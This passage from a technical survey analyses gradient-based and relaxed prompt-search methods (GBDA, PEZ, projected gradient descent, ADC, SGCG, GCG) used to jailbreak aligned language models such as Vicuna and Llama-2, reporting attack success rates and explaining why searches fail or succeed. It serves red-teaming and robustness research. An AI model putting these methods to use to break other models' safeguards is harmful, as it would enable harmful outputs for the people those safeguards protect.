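GBDA, the weaker of the two searches that Carlini and colleagues tried on Vicuna, optimizes a probability distribution over prompts. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) keep a table $\Theta$ with one adjustable number for each pair of position and vocabulary token. A softmax turns each position's row into probabilities by exponentiating the numbers and dividing by their sum. GBDA adjusts the numbers to lower the average loss of prompts drawn from these probabilities.

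A draw jumps from one token to another, so it has no useful gradient. GBDA replaces it with a Gumbel-softmax sample, which gives token $j$ at position $i$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T)}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is noise from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the token with the largest $\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij}$ an exact draw from the probabilities. When the temperature $T$ is low, that token gets nearly all the weight, and when it is high, the weights are almost even.

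In the example above, a distribution with half its probability on each token has an average loss of 3, but a high-temperature sample lies near the mixture and has a loss close to 0.2. Lowering the temperature brings the samples closer to real tokens and narrows this gap. But it doesn't concentrate the distribution on one token, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024). Each sample may be almost one-hot while $a$ and $b$ remain equally likely. With two equally likely tokens at each of 20 positions, there are about a million possible prompts, and many of them may be bad. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some draws can fail even after a successful optimization, so they draw repeatedly until one works.

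On news stories, GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT-based topic classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, even with penalties for unnatural wording and changes of meaning. But any wrong topic counted as a success, and GBDA has done much worse when the goal is to make a language model produce particular words.

### Keeping an unrounded copy

PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, relaxes the embeddings themselves. Each position holds a free vector, which need not be a mixture of tokens. At every step, PEZ rounds the vectors $P$ to the nearest token embeddings $P'$, computes the gradient there and applies it to the unrounded copy:

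$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'} L(P')$$

$\gamma$ is the step size. The idea comes from training networks whose weights can take only two values. If the trainer rounds after every update, updates too small to flip a weight are lost, but keeping a continuous copy of the weights lets those updates add up.

Suppose token $a$ lies at 0 on a line, token $b$ lies at 1, and each step toward $b$ has length 0.1. A search that rounds its position to the nearest token after every step returns to $a$ each time and never reaches $b$. Wen and colleagues report this kind of stagnation in earlier methods when the nearest tokens were far away and the step size was badly tuned. PEZ keeps an unrounded copy of the position between steps, so after six steps the copy reaches 0.6 and rounds to $b$.

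PEZ computes every gradient at real tokens, so the low loss of a mixture can't mislead it. But it is vulnerable to the same error as GCG, because it uses the slope at one token to move towards another. It also doesn't evaluate the exact loss to reject bad moves. With the loss from the earlier example, the slope at $a$ points towards $b$ and the slope at $b$ points back towards $a$, so PEZ would switch between the two indefinitely, with a loss of 3 each time.

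### Projected gradient descent over token weights

Geisler and colleagues adjust the mixture weights directly. A gradient step can make some weights negative or change their sum, so the search then moves each row to the nearest valid set of weights. This projection subtracts the same number $\psi$ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

$$w_i = \max(s_i - \psi,\, 0)$$

The projection sets $\psi$ so that the weights add up to 1. For example, if a step produces (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), then $\psi$ is 0.2 and the new weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0). This removes the third token completely, which a softmax can't do because its weights are never exactly zero.

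A second projection limits how evenly the weight is spread, using the Gini index:

$$G = 1 - \sum_i w_i^2$$

$G$ is 0 for a one-hot vector. For (0.7, 0.3) it is 0.42, and a limit of 0.32 would push the weights apart to (0.8, 0.2). (The comparison in the published pseudocode is reversed, which would make the weights more even, but this is probably a misprint.) After each step, the search also takes the token with the largest weight at every position, computes the exact loss of the resulting prompt and keeps the best prompt so far. If progress stalls, it restarts from the best prompt.

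In tests on Vicuna, the Gini limit made little difference. The average loss was 0.085 without it and 0.078 with it, and the standard errors were about 0.01. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, suggest why this choice matters. If a softmax produces the weights, the slope of the loss with respect to token $k$'s adjustable number is

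$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = w_k \Big( s_k - \sum_j w_j s_j \Big)$$

where $s$ is the one-hot gradient. A token with a weight of 0.0001 therefore has its score scaled down ten-thousandfold, and it can hardly recover even if it becomes the best choice. Weights that the search adjusts directly don't have this problem. But this can't be the whole explanation for GBDA's weakness, because GBDA uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels much of the scaling.

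Rounding remains difficult even when few tokens are left at each position. In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, the projections narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens to about ten per position, but ten options at each of 20 positions still allow $10^{20}$ prompts. Geisler and colleagues note that many steps can pass before a rounded prompt improves on the best one found so far. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also rounds at every step and keeps the best prompt, but it uses a loss based on replies sampled from the model.

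### Tightening the constraint as the loss falls

ADC, the method of Hu and colleagues, also adjusts the weights directly. They found that the loss rose sharply if they simply rounded the optimized weights, because most positions still mixed many tokens. ADC therefore limits each position to its $S$ heaviest tokens, where

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly})$$

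With eleven wrong predictions, $S$ is about 60,000, which exceeds the vocabulary of 32,000 and so restricts nothing. With three wrong predictions $S$ is 20, and with one it is 2.7, so ADC lets 14 of the 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. When every prediction is right, $S$ is 1 and the whole prompt consists of real tokens. ADC applies the restriction throughout the search, so the final rounding changes little.

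Hu and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed values of $S$. The attack success rates were:

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna | Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Llama-2, the search did poorly when it could not mix tokens and failed completely when it could always mix three. The second result is consistent with the rounding problem, since a search can reach a low loss with three tokens at each position, and nothing then pushes it toward a single token.

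ADC also depends heavily on momentum. Reducing momentum from 0.99 to zero cut the success rate from 96.2% to 4.0% on Llama-2 and from 99.8% to 11.9% on Vicuna. Hu and colleagues explain that the gradient at a single point may not be very helpful under a sparsity constraint. Cutting the mixture down to a few tokens is a large move, so a relaxed search with a tight constraint has some of the same difficulty as using gradients to choose token swaps.

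### Relaxed search against GCG

Geisler and colleagues ran three searches on Vicuna for 60 seconds per request. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, judged by a list of refusal phrases. At the reported speeds, GCG had time for about 18 steps and projected gradient descent for about 1,700. The result shows that relaxation can make fast early progress, but not that it finds better prompts in the end. The times also depend on projected gradient descent working on 25 requests in parallel.

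Hu and colleagues ran longer searches. ADC used 16 random starting points and up to 5,000 steps for each. A hybrid, ADC+, used eight starting points and, if none succeeded, passed the best prompt to GCG for 100 steps. The first task was to make the model comply with a request, and the second was to make it output an exact string:

| Model and task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, comply | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
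| Llama-2-7B, exact string | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna, comply | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Vicuna, exact string | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr, comply | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr, exact string | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

They estimate ADC's maximum compute at 93% of GCG's, and ADC+'s at 67%. This estimate counts a backward pass as one forward pass, because the search needs gradients only for the input. If a backward pass counted as two forward passes, ADC would have used about a quarter more compute than GCG, but ADC+ would still have used less.

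On Llama-2, ADC and GCG each succeeded on fewer than half of the exact strings, but running ADC and then GCG succeeded on three quarters. Hu and colleagues observe that ADC slows down once the loss is low, because its step size is large and fixed. GCG can then complete the search by swapping individual tokens. Relaxation seems useful for finding a promising region but not for choosing the last few tokens.

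Later comparisons favour swaps. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked methods at equal compute, GBDA and PEZ trailed GCG, and the ranking was much the same by attack success as by loss. Among the published methods tested in *Claudini*, which included GBDA, projected gradient descent and ADC, a variant of GCG did best. *Claudini* used random-token targets, which are closer to Hu and colleagues' exact strings than to their compliance task, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict ADC's advantage in compliance.

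#### Recovering prompts for images

Williams and colleagues found a different ranking on a harmless task, recovering the prompt behind a generated image. They gave PEZ, GCG and random swaps 3,000 steps each. Equal step counts favoured GCG and random swaps, which tested 512 candidates per step, while PEZ needed only one forward and one backward pass. PEZ's prompts still produced images closer to the originals than the other two methods' prompts did, and about as close as the images produced from an automatic captioning program's prompts. GCG did about as well as random swaps.

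However, GCG slightly outperformed PEZ on the CLIP score that the searches were maximizing. GCG and random swaps found a good prompt within about 20 steps and then hardly improved. PEZ's score rose slowly, with sharp peaks, and its typical prompt was much worse than its best, so PEZ depends on saving the best prompt it has visited. One would expect this pattern from a search that follows gradients across token boundaries without checking the result.

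Williams and colleagues leave open why PEZ works here when it failed against chat models in the original GCG experiments. One possible reason is that many different prompts describe an image fairly well, so a search only needs to find roughly the right words. By contrast, forcing an exact reply may require a particular combination of tokens, and a small rounding error could make the prompt fail.

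### Searching for the exact original prompt

Model inversion is the task of working out which prompt produced a given output. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, developed a relaxed search for this called SODA. Its loss measures how far the model's next-token probabilities differ from the ones produced by the original prompt. SODA gives each position a vector $z$ of adjustable numbers, starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

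1. Apply a softmax with a low temperature (0.05) to $z$, pass the resulting mixture of embeddings through the model and compute the gradient.
2. Update $z$ with a modified version of Adam.
3. Multiply $z$ by 0.9, so that old updates fade.
4. Round to the heaviest token at each position, and stop if the loss of that prompt is practically zero.
5. Clear Adam's memory of earlier gradients every 50 steps, and restart from random values of $z$ every 1,500.

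The third step halves an update's influence in about seven iterations, so a token keeps a high weight only if the gradient continues to favour it. The modified Adam omits the correction for running averages that start at zero. This makes steps larger just after each reset, which may help the search leave a poor solution.

These details matter more than the relaxation. On a small model trained on children's stories, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens. The rate fell to 20.0% without the decay, 44.2% without the resets, and 45.5% with Adam's correction restored. With all three changes it was 23.4%, about the same as for plain gradient descent on the embeddings.

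In similar worst-case computing time, PEZ recovered 14.1% of the prompts and GCG 11.8%. Skapars and colleagues conclude that gradients at continuous inputs are more useful than gradients at real tokens. The strong result for plain embedding search supports this, but PEZ's result doesn't, because PEZ also takes its gradients at real tokens. The advantage also depends on the loss. When the searches had only the output text and not the probabilities, SODA recovered 3.6% of the prompts and GCG 1.7%.

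### Combining soft updates with exact checks

ADC+ runs a relaxed search first and GCG afterwards. Wang, Wang and Shang (2025), in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, combine the two approaches within every step. Their method, Soft Greedy Coordinate Gradient (SGCG), keeps a table of token probabilities $\pi$, as GBDA does, but it also stores the random numbers that determine the current draw. The token at a position is

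$$x = \arg\max_j \left[\log \pi_j - \log(-\log \epsilon_j)\right]$$

where each $\epsilon_j$ lies between 0 and 1. Fixing these numbers fixes the token, so the search optimizes one definite prompt instead of an average over many.

At each step, SGCG picks a position, adjusts that position's token probabilities using the gradient, and draws new random numbers. The model then computes the exact loss with the resulting token, and SGCG keeps the change only if this loss is the lowest among the last several candidates. When computing the gradient, SGCG treats the choice of a maximum as if it passed its input through unchanged. The model receives only real tokens, so there is no final rounding. The probabilities retain information from earlier gradients, which GCG discards after every step.

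Wang, Wang and Shang tested SGCG on prompts for classifying text. It was more accurate than GCG on five of six datasets with GPT-2 Large, mostly by small margins, and on three of six with the smaller OPT-350M. Removing the exact check had a larger effect. SGCG's accuracy on OPT-350M fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on film reviews and from 84.0% to 68.1% on product reviews, although it rose slightly on a third dataset. When the task was to make Llama-2 output three random tokens, SGCG reached a loss of 2.86 and GCG reached 3.33.

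Researchers continued to use relaxations in 2026. Soft-GCG, from Çakar, Guan and Kehe's *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), returns to the Gumbel-softmax to make GCG faster. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tries PEZ and unrounded prompts as alternatives to GCG for changing a model's internal vectors. Turbal and colleagues object that converting to tokens at the end loses precision that continuous methods gained during optimization. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) avoids token-by-token rounding. Its method trains a continuous prompt in rounds and expresses the result in ordinary words, so the text has to preserve the prompt's effect but not its position among the embeddings.

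## The size and roughness of the search space

Even if the exact effect of each individual swap were known, a search would still have to find a good prompt among an enormous number of bad ones. Whether it succeeds seems to depend more on how the effects of different swaps interact than on the size of the search space. Searches of larger spaces often succeed, and the same search in the same space can succeed from one starting point and fail from another.

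### Counting the prompts

With 20 adjustable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts, or about $10^{90}$. GCG's budget of 256,000 evaluations would cover only 40% of the single-token swaps available at its first step. The table shows how many prompts differ from a given prompt in exactly one, two or three positions, and how long testing them all would take at about 87 prompts per second, the speed of Li and colleagues' GCG runs.

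| Positions changed | Number of prompts | Time to test them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 640,000 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 71 years |
| 3 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 14 million years |

These numbers rule out exhaustive search, but they don't make every search hard. Suppose the loss were a sum of separate contributions, one from the token at each position. A search could then find the best token for each position by testing all 640,000 single swaps, which would take two hours, and combine these tokens into the best of all $10^{90}$ prompts. Any prompt is also at most 20 swaps away from any other, so a search that usually moved in the right direction would need few swaps.

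### A larger space that is easier to search

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, so a prompt of 20 tokens takes about 300. A prompt of 20 embeddings, each made of 4,096 16-bit numbers, takes about 1.3 million. Searching over embeddings is still much easier than searching over tokens, so size is not the main obstacle.

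Searching over embeddings is easier than searching over token prompts partly because gradients guide small steps well. The embedding space also contains every token prompt and a vast number of other inputs, many of which may also produce the target. The comparison therefore shows that a large space can be easy to search, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from better guidance and how much from the additional solutions.

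In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) hypothesizes that the number of output bits an attacker can determine is proportional to the number of input bits the attacker controls. On this view, token prompts are hard to find because the token space is too small.

To test this, he let gradient descent change the input vectors at the first $a$ positions of a random text, and looked for the longest string of random tokens he could make the model produce. He defined the maximum length $t_{\max}$ as the length at which half the attempts succeed, and found that it grew in proportion to $a$:

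$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, $\kappa$ was 24, so one input vector could determine about 24 output tokens. This vector has 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits, and 24 random tokens from the model's vocabulary of 50,304 contain about 378 bits. The attack therefore used about 22 input bits for each output bit. The ratio was between 15 and 25 for five Pythia models of different sizes, but 49 for Phi-1.

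Fort then attacked Pythia-70M with real tokens. He went through the first positions from left to right, tried every token in the vocabulary at each one and kept the best. This search used no gradients, so errors in the linear estimate could not affect it. It needed about eight input tokens for each output token, so about eight input bits for each output bit. Tokens gave somewhat more control per bit than vectors did, and he attributes this to the model having learned from tokens.

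The two ratios are within a factor of three, although a vector has more than 500 times as many bits as a token. This supports the hypothesis, but only on one tiny model. The figure for vectors counts all 16 bits of each number, and if only six mattered, the ratios would be about equal. The token search also never returned to an earlier position, so a better search might need fewer than eight tokens.

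The number of bits also can't predict whether a search will succeed unless we consider the target. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation exactly. At Fort's rate, ten prompt tokens should determine only one or two tokens of the continuation, but the 208 continuations in their final set averaged 8.4 tokens. These targets were sentences the model had produced after ordinary text, so they were far more probable than random strings.

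Each of these searches tested at most 12,800 prompts, less than 3% of the single swaps available at the start. Rakotonirina and colleagues discarded the searches that failed, so we can't infer a success rate. But the successes show that GCG can find a solution among roughly $10^{47}$ prompts after testing very few of them.

### A proof of worst-case hardness

Wang and colleagues prove that prompt search is NP-hard if one assumes nothing about the network's structure. An efficient method that worked for every network would therefore also solve a large class of other problems efficiently, including many scheduling and routing problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

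The proof translates logical formulas into networks. A formula in the required form has variables that can be true or false, grouped into clauses of three. For example:

$$(X_1 \lor X_2 \lor \lnot X_3) \land (\lnot X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". A clause is true if at least one of its entries is true, and the formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all its clauses true. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula of this form is satisfiable is NP-hard.

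The network has one input $x_i$ for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It represents $\lnot X_i$ by $1 - x_i$. For each clause, it adds up the three entries and applies the function

$$s(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network's output $f$ is minus the sum of these results, so with $k$ clauses it reaches $-k$ exactly when all of them are true.

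In the example, setting only $X_1$ to true satisfies the first clause but not the second, so $f = -1$. Setting $X_2$ to true as well satisfies the whole formula, so $f = -2$.

To turn this into a prompt search, Wang and colleagues embed the small network in a language model so that one output token's score depends on $f$ and all other scores are constant. The target loss is then lowest when the formula is satisfied. The published loss lacks a minus sign, but reversing the sign of the score fixes this. A method that could always find the lowest loss could therefore decide whether any formula is satisfiable.

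Relaxing the inputs of the same network can be very misleading. If every input is allowed to be one half, each entry is also one half and each clause adds up to 1.5. The network then outputs $-k$, a perfect score, for every formula, even one that no true/false assignment satisfies. A relaxed search can therefore reach this score immediately without finding any information about the answer.

NP-hardness can't explain why gradients work worse for text than for images. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks is also NP-hard, yet gradient attacks easily defeat the many image classifiers that are ReLU networks. A worst-case proof shows only that some networks are hard to search, and these may be very different from the ones developers train.

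The theorem also can't explain the differences between language models. Wang and colleagues' random swaps nearly always succeeded against Mistral but mostly failed against Llama-2. The theorem applies equally to both, so the difference must come from something particular to each network.

### Local minima

A prompt is a local minimum under single swaps if its loss isn't the lowest possible but no single swap lowers it. Suppose a search can change two positions, and the losses are as follows:

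| | Second token unchanged | Second token swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First token unchanged | 2 | 3 |
| First token swapped | 3 | 0 |

Either swap alone raises the loss from 2 to 3. If their effects added up, making both would raise it to 4, but it falls to 0. For example, in a search for a prompt that makes a model continue with "mustard", changing "red wine" to "hot dog" would help, while "hot wine" and "red dog" might both be worse than the original.

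Unlike curvature within one swap, this problem would remain even with perfect estimates. Computing the exact loss of every single swap would still show that each of the two swaps is harmful on its own. Finding the improvement requires testing pairs, and testing every pair would take 71 years. The size of the space therefore matters most when the loss is rough, meaning that it has many such local minima.

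GCG can sometimes get past the barrier, because it adopts the best candidate in each batch even if the loss rises. In the example, it might make the first swap if every other candidate in the batch were worse. The second swap would then have to be on the shortlist, and even then it would have only about a one in ten chance of being in the next batch. Relaxed searches can avoid the barrier by changing both positions together, if the gradient points that way.

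### Repeating a search from the same start

If repeated searches from the same prompt end with very different results, local minima are one possible cause. Cardoso and colleagues tested for this variation in their work on feature visualization. They ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts for 50 directions in Gemma 2 2B, mostly ones that had been difficult for GCG. To compare directions, they divided each final activation by the highest activation from any text in a reference dataset.

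The median gap between the best and worst of the three runs was 0.20, a fifth of the reference activation. The runs differed only in GCG's random choice of candidates. With just three runs per starting prompt, the full range of possible results was probably wider.

Cardoso and colleagues attribute the spread to local minima. This is plausible, but the runs were short and tested only 32 candidates per step for each prompt. Some runs may have stopped at prompts that a single swap would have improved, because the search hadn't sampled that swap. Distinguishing the two cases would require testing every possible swap at the final prompts.

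The result still contrasts sharply with Mądry and colleagues' attacks on images, which ended with similar losses even from different starting points.

Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether favoring natural wording would smooth out the narrow valleys and sharp local minima. They added a penalty for improbable text to GCG's loss and tried four penalty strengths. Stronger penalties lowered the final activations across the whole set, so at least this way of smoothing the loss didn't help.

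### The effect of the starting point

The two starting prompts in that experiment were text generated by Gemma and a string of random tokens. The generated text led to a higher activation in 62% of the comparisons. This advantage is modest, especially since Cardoso and colleagues had picked these two prompts because they were the best and worst of six in an earlier test.

A better-informed start can make a much larger difference. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that made a model behave as it did under a hidden original prompt. The task was harmless, and the originals were 100 ordinary instructions. For each one, they sampled 100 replies from Vicuna and searched for a prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. They measured success by the KL divergence, which indicates how much two probability distributions differ and is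 zero when they are identical.

GCG started either from arbitrary tokens or from a prompt that GPT-4 guessed after reading the replies. The informed start gave a closer match on 90% of the prompts. Without further optimization, GPT-4's guesses did about as well as GCG from arbitrary tokens, and GCG improved on them in more than 90% of cases, so they weren't already good solutions. Both starts used the same model, vocabulary and search method, so the size of the search space can't explain the difference.

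Attacks on aligned models are also sensitive to where the search starts. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, ran GCG against Llama-2 with 16 candidates per step. The attack succeeded on 50% of test requests when it started from a row of identical punctuation marks and on 22% when it started from random tokens. Starting from the results of earlier successful searches raised the rate to as much as 100%.

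They also attacked the model by changing its input vectors directly. This attack always succeeded, whatever the start, and took a median of about 14 steps from each of the two uninformed starts. A better start only made it faster. In the token search, by contrast, the start often determined whether the attack succeeded within 500 steps.

LeVi and colleagues tested whether initial loss predicts how long a search takes. For each request they compared 18 starts on Llama-2, and the median rank correlation between initial loss and the number of steps to success was 0.74. So the loss seems to provide some guidance over longer distances, even if individual swaps are unpredictable. But many of the starts came from earlier attacks, which may have given them both a low loss and other useful properties. Of the two uninformed starts, random tokens had the lower average initial loss (1.87 against 2.15)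 but succeeded less often.

#### Approaching the model in stages

The functional homotopy method of Wang and colleagues starts its search from prompts that worked on versions of the model with weakened safety training. From these starting points, it reached a 99.5% success rate on Llama-2 after 1,000 steps, compared with 63.5% for ordinary GCG.

But the warm-started search used random swaps, so it is fairer to compare it with random swaps from an ordinary start, which succeeded on 37.5% of requests. The same comparison on Llama-3 shows a gain of about 30 percentage points. In each comparison, both searches had the same method for generating swaps, the same final model and the same number of possible prompts.

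The gain per unit of computation is smaller than these figures suggest. When an intermediate stage fails, the method tries an easier version, and Wang and colleagues don't count the steps spent on the failed attempt. Some warm-started searches therefore exceeded, in total, the 1,000-step limit on ordinary searches.

In a test on 25 difficult requests where ordinary GCG had failed, the staged search solved all of them when it began with the easiest version of the model. Successful prompts therefore existed for these requests, but GCG had not found them. When the staged search began with a version closer to the original, it solved 13 on Llama-2 and 6 on Llama-3.

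It is less clear that GCG had been stuck in local minima. When Wang and colleagues tested the staged search's intermediate prompts on the original model, the average loss fell fairly steadily. An average can hide temporary rises in individual searches, but this fall suggests that a mostly downhill route may often have existed. The easier versions of the model may have made that route easier to find.

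### How much each token matters

Prompts found by optimization look like a few relevant words mixed with junk, but Melamed and colleagues conclude that they depend on all their tokens in a way that natural prompts do not. If the junk had no effect, the search would involve only a few positions. To test this, they replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a placeholder for unknown text and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The changes were generally larger for optimized prompts than for natural ones, and in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, very few tokens of the optimized prompts could be replaced without any effect.

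Later experiments complicate this picture. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens from their ten-token prompts as long as the model still gave exactly the same continuation. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, and about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. The last token was almost always essential. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, also deleted single tokens and found that one token had a much larger effect than the others, most of which had little. They found a similar pattern in natural prompts.

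These findings may be compatible. The 2023 test covered only the first six positions, so in longer prompts it left out the dominant last token. A token that matters much less than the last one can still matter more than a typical token in a natural prompt. The placeholder may also disturb the model, whereas a deletion adds no new token.

However, none of these tests shows that the loss is rough. If each of 20 tokens independently lowered the loss by 0.1, the loss would depend on all of them, but a search could find them one at a time. Local minima require interactions between tokens. Detecting an interaction requires making two changes separately and then together, and checking whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

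Shuffling a prompt's tokens gives some indirect evidence, since order would not matter if each token had the same effect in every position. Melamed and colleagues shuffled both natural and optimized prompts. For the Pythia models, the natural prompt was more sensitive to order in essentially all of the 100 pairs. For Mistral, this was true of only 25% of the pairs, and for Vicuna there was no clear difference. So optimized prompts can depend on order, but in some models they do so less than natural prompts.

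Rakotonirina and colleagues also searched near each solution by removing the unnecessary tokens and then replacing each remaining one with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. On average, 303 of the replacements for a token left the continuation exactly the same. A typical prompt had about eight tokens left, so roughly 2,400 of its 80,000 single-token swaps were also solutions. These were concentrated at a few positions, and half of the tokens had 15 or fewer working replacements. Most of the swaps that changed the continuation changed it drastically.

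This is the closest available evidence on how the space changes with each swap, but it covers only prompts that already work, and it measures changes in the output instead of the loss. A swap that ruins the exact continuation might raise the loss only slightly, and the search could then still recover.

### Measuring roughness directly

Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms have a standard measure of roughness, which *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020) applies to the design of neural networks. Start with one solution, change it slightly, change the result slightly, and so on, recording the score each time. For prompt search, each change would be a random swap and the score would be the target loss $L_t$. The autocorrelation at distance $k$ is then

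$$\rho(k) = \frac{\text{average of } (L_t - \bar{L})(L_{t+k} - \bar{L})}{\text{average of } (L_t - \bar{L})^2}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over the walk. A value of $\rho(1)$ close to 1 means that prompts one swap apart usually have similar losses. A value near 0 means that the loss of one says almost nothing about the loss of the other.

A simple model shows how this relates to interactions. Suppose the loss is the sum of 20 random contributions, and each contribution depends on the tokens at $m$ positions. A random swap changes $m$ of the 20 contributions on average and leaves the rest alone, so

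$$\rho(1) = 1 - \frac{m}{20}$$

If each contribution depends on one position, $\rho(1)$ is 0.95 and there are no interactions. If it depends on five, $\rho(1)$ is 0.75, and if it depends on all 20, $\rho(1)$ is 0. The neuroevolution study's threshold for smoothness, 0.15, would be too low here, because with $m = 5$ the loss would easily exceed it but could still have many local minima.

*Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), a study of piano fingering, combines autocorrelation with a measure of neutrality, or how often small changes leave the score unchanged. Rakotonirina and colleagues' replacement counts measure neutrality around successful prompts. But few studies directly measure how the target loss varies with the number of changed tokens.

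The nearest counterpart concerns whole instructions in ordinary language. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used language models to rewrite instructions for three tasks and measured how accurately another model performed each task with them. They then represented each instruction as a vector and calculated how quickly differences in accuracy grew with the distance between vectors. For labelling financial terms, accuracy remained correlated over about four times the distance found for the other two tasks, which involved financial formulas and everyday apps.

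Zhu and colleagues conclude that roughness alone doesn't determine which search method works best, because different methods performed best on the two rougher tasks. The evidence for this is weak, since the best method's lead was one percentage point on 200 test items and 0.6 points on 168. We also can't infer much about GCG from their results, because they measured distance by similarity of meaning among sensible instructions, whereas GCG can replace a token with any other and usually produces nonsensical text.

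Measuring roughness for token swaps would need little computation, since a walk of 1,000 random swaps would take about 12 seconds at the speed of Li and colleagues' GCG runs. Choosing where to walk is harder, because almost all prompts are random strings that a search soon leaves behind. The neuroevolution study handled a similar problem by using walks meant to stay in regions that a real search would visit. For prompt search, one could start walks from prompts saved at different stages of GCG runs and see whether the loss gets rougher as the search nears the target.

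## Tests in which a solution is known to exist

In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, a talk about the 2023 experiments on Vicuna, Carlini gives "The attack is bad" and "The alignment worked" as the two possible explanations for a failed search. When a solution is known to exist, a failed search means that the attack is bad.

We can also use such problems to judge how much weight to give a failure elsewhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some prompt works on an aligned model. If a search that finds 95% of existing solutions finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the search finds only 11% of them, the chance falls to 47%, so the failure is very weak evidence that no such prompt exists.

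### Building cases by brute force

Carlini and colleagues built their test cases with GPT-2. They started from prompts, because even brute force might never find a prompt for a target chosen in advance. They took short texts from Wikipedia, put many different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded what the model produced next. For example, the next token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to produce a closing bracket instead, which becomes the target. A search passes if it finds any sequence that produces the target, even if brute force found a different one.

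When there were too many sequences to try, they sampled a million. They chose targets with a probability of about one in a million, and varied both the length of the target and the number of adjustable tokens (2, 5, 10 or 20). They then ran ARCA and GBDA, first with the original number of tokens and then with more. Averaged over eight sets of cases, the pass rates were:

| Adjustable tokens | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
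| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Extra tokens helped both searches, although they made the search space vastly larger. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed in more than two thirds of the cases.

If one sequence in a million solves a case, 256,000 random guesses would solve about 23% of the cases. A standard GCG run tests that many prompts, but ARCA may have tested far fewer, so it didn't necessarily do worse than random guessing.

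We can't assume that ARCA's 11.1% success rate applies to Vicuna. On GPT-2, ARCA had produced toxic phrases in 67% to 84% of attempts, so its success depends heavily on the target text. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. They argue that a search that fails on such an easy model is unlikely to succeed on an aligned one. This is a good reason not to treat ARCA's failures on Vicuna as proof of robustness, but it isn't evidence that Vicuna has a working prompt, because a weak search would fail whether or not one exists.

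### The conjecture and GCG

The evidence that Vicuna might be vulnerable came from the image attacks, which succeeded every time. Carlini and colleagues put practically no limit on how much the pixels could change, but small changes were enough. They conjectured that a better text search might succeed against an otherwise aligned model, because the image attacks had worked and existing text searches had failed on problems with known solutions. They acknowledge that the conjecture doesn't follow from these results, since the harmful images might have no equivalent in tokens.

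GCG appeared a month later, in July 2023, and Carlini was one of its authors. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reports that GCG made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests and produce 88 of 100 target strings exactly. PEZ and GBDA produced none of the strings. The targets differed from those in the earlier experiments, but the result confirmed the conjecture for Vicuna and made weak search the likely explanation for most of ARCA's failures.

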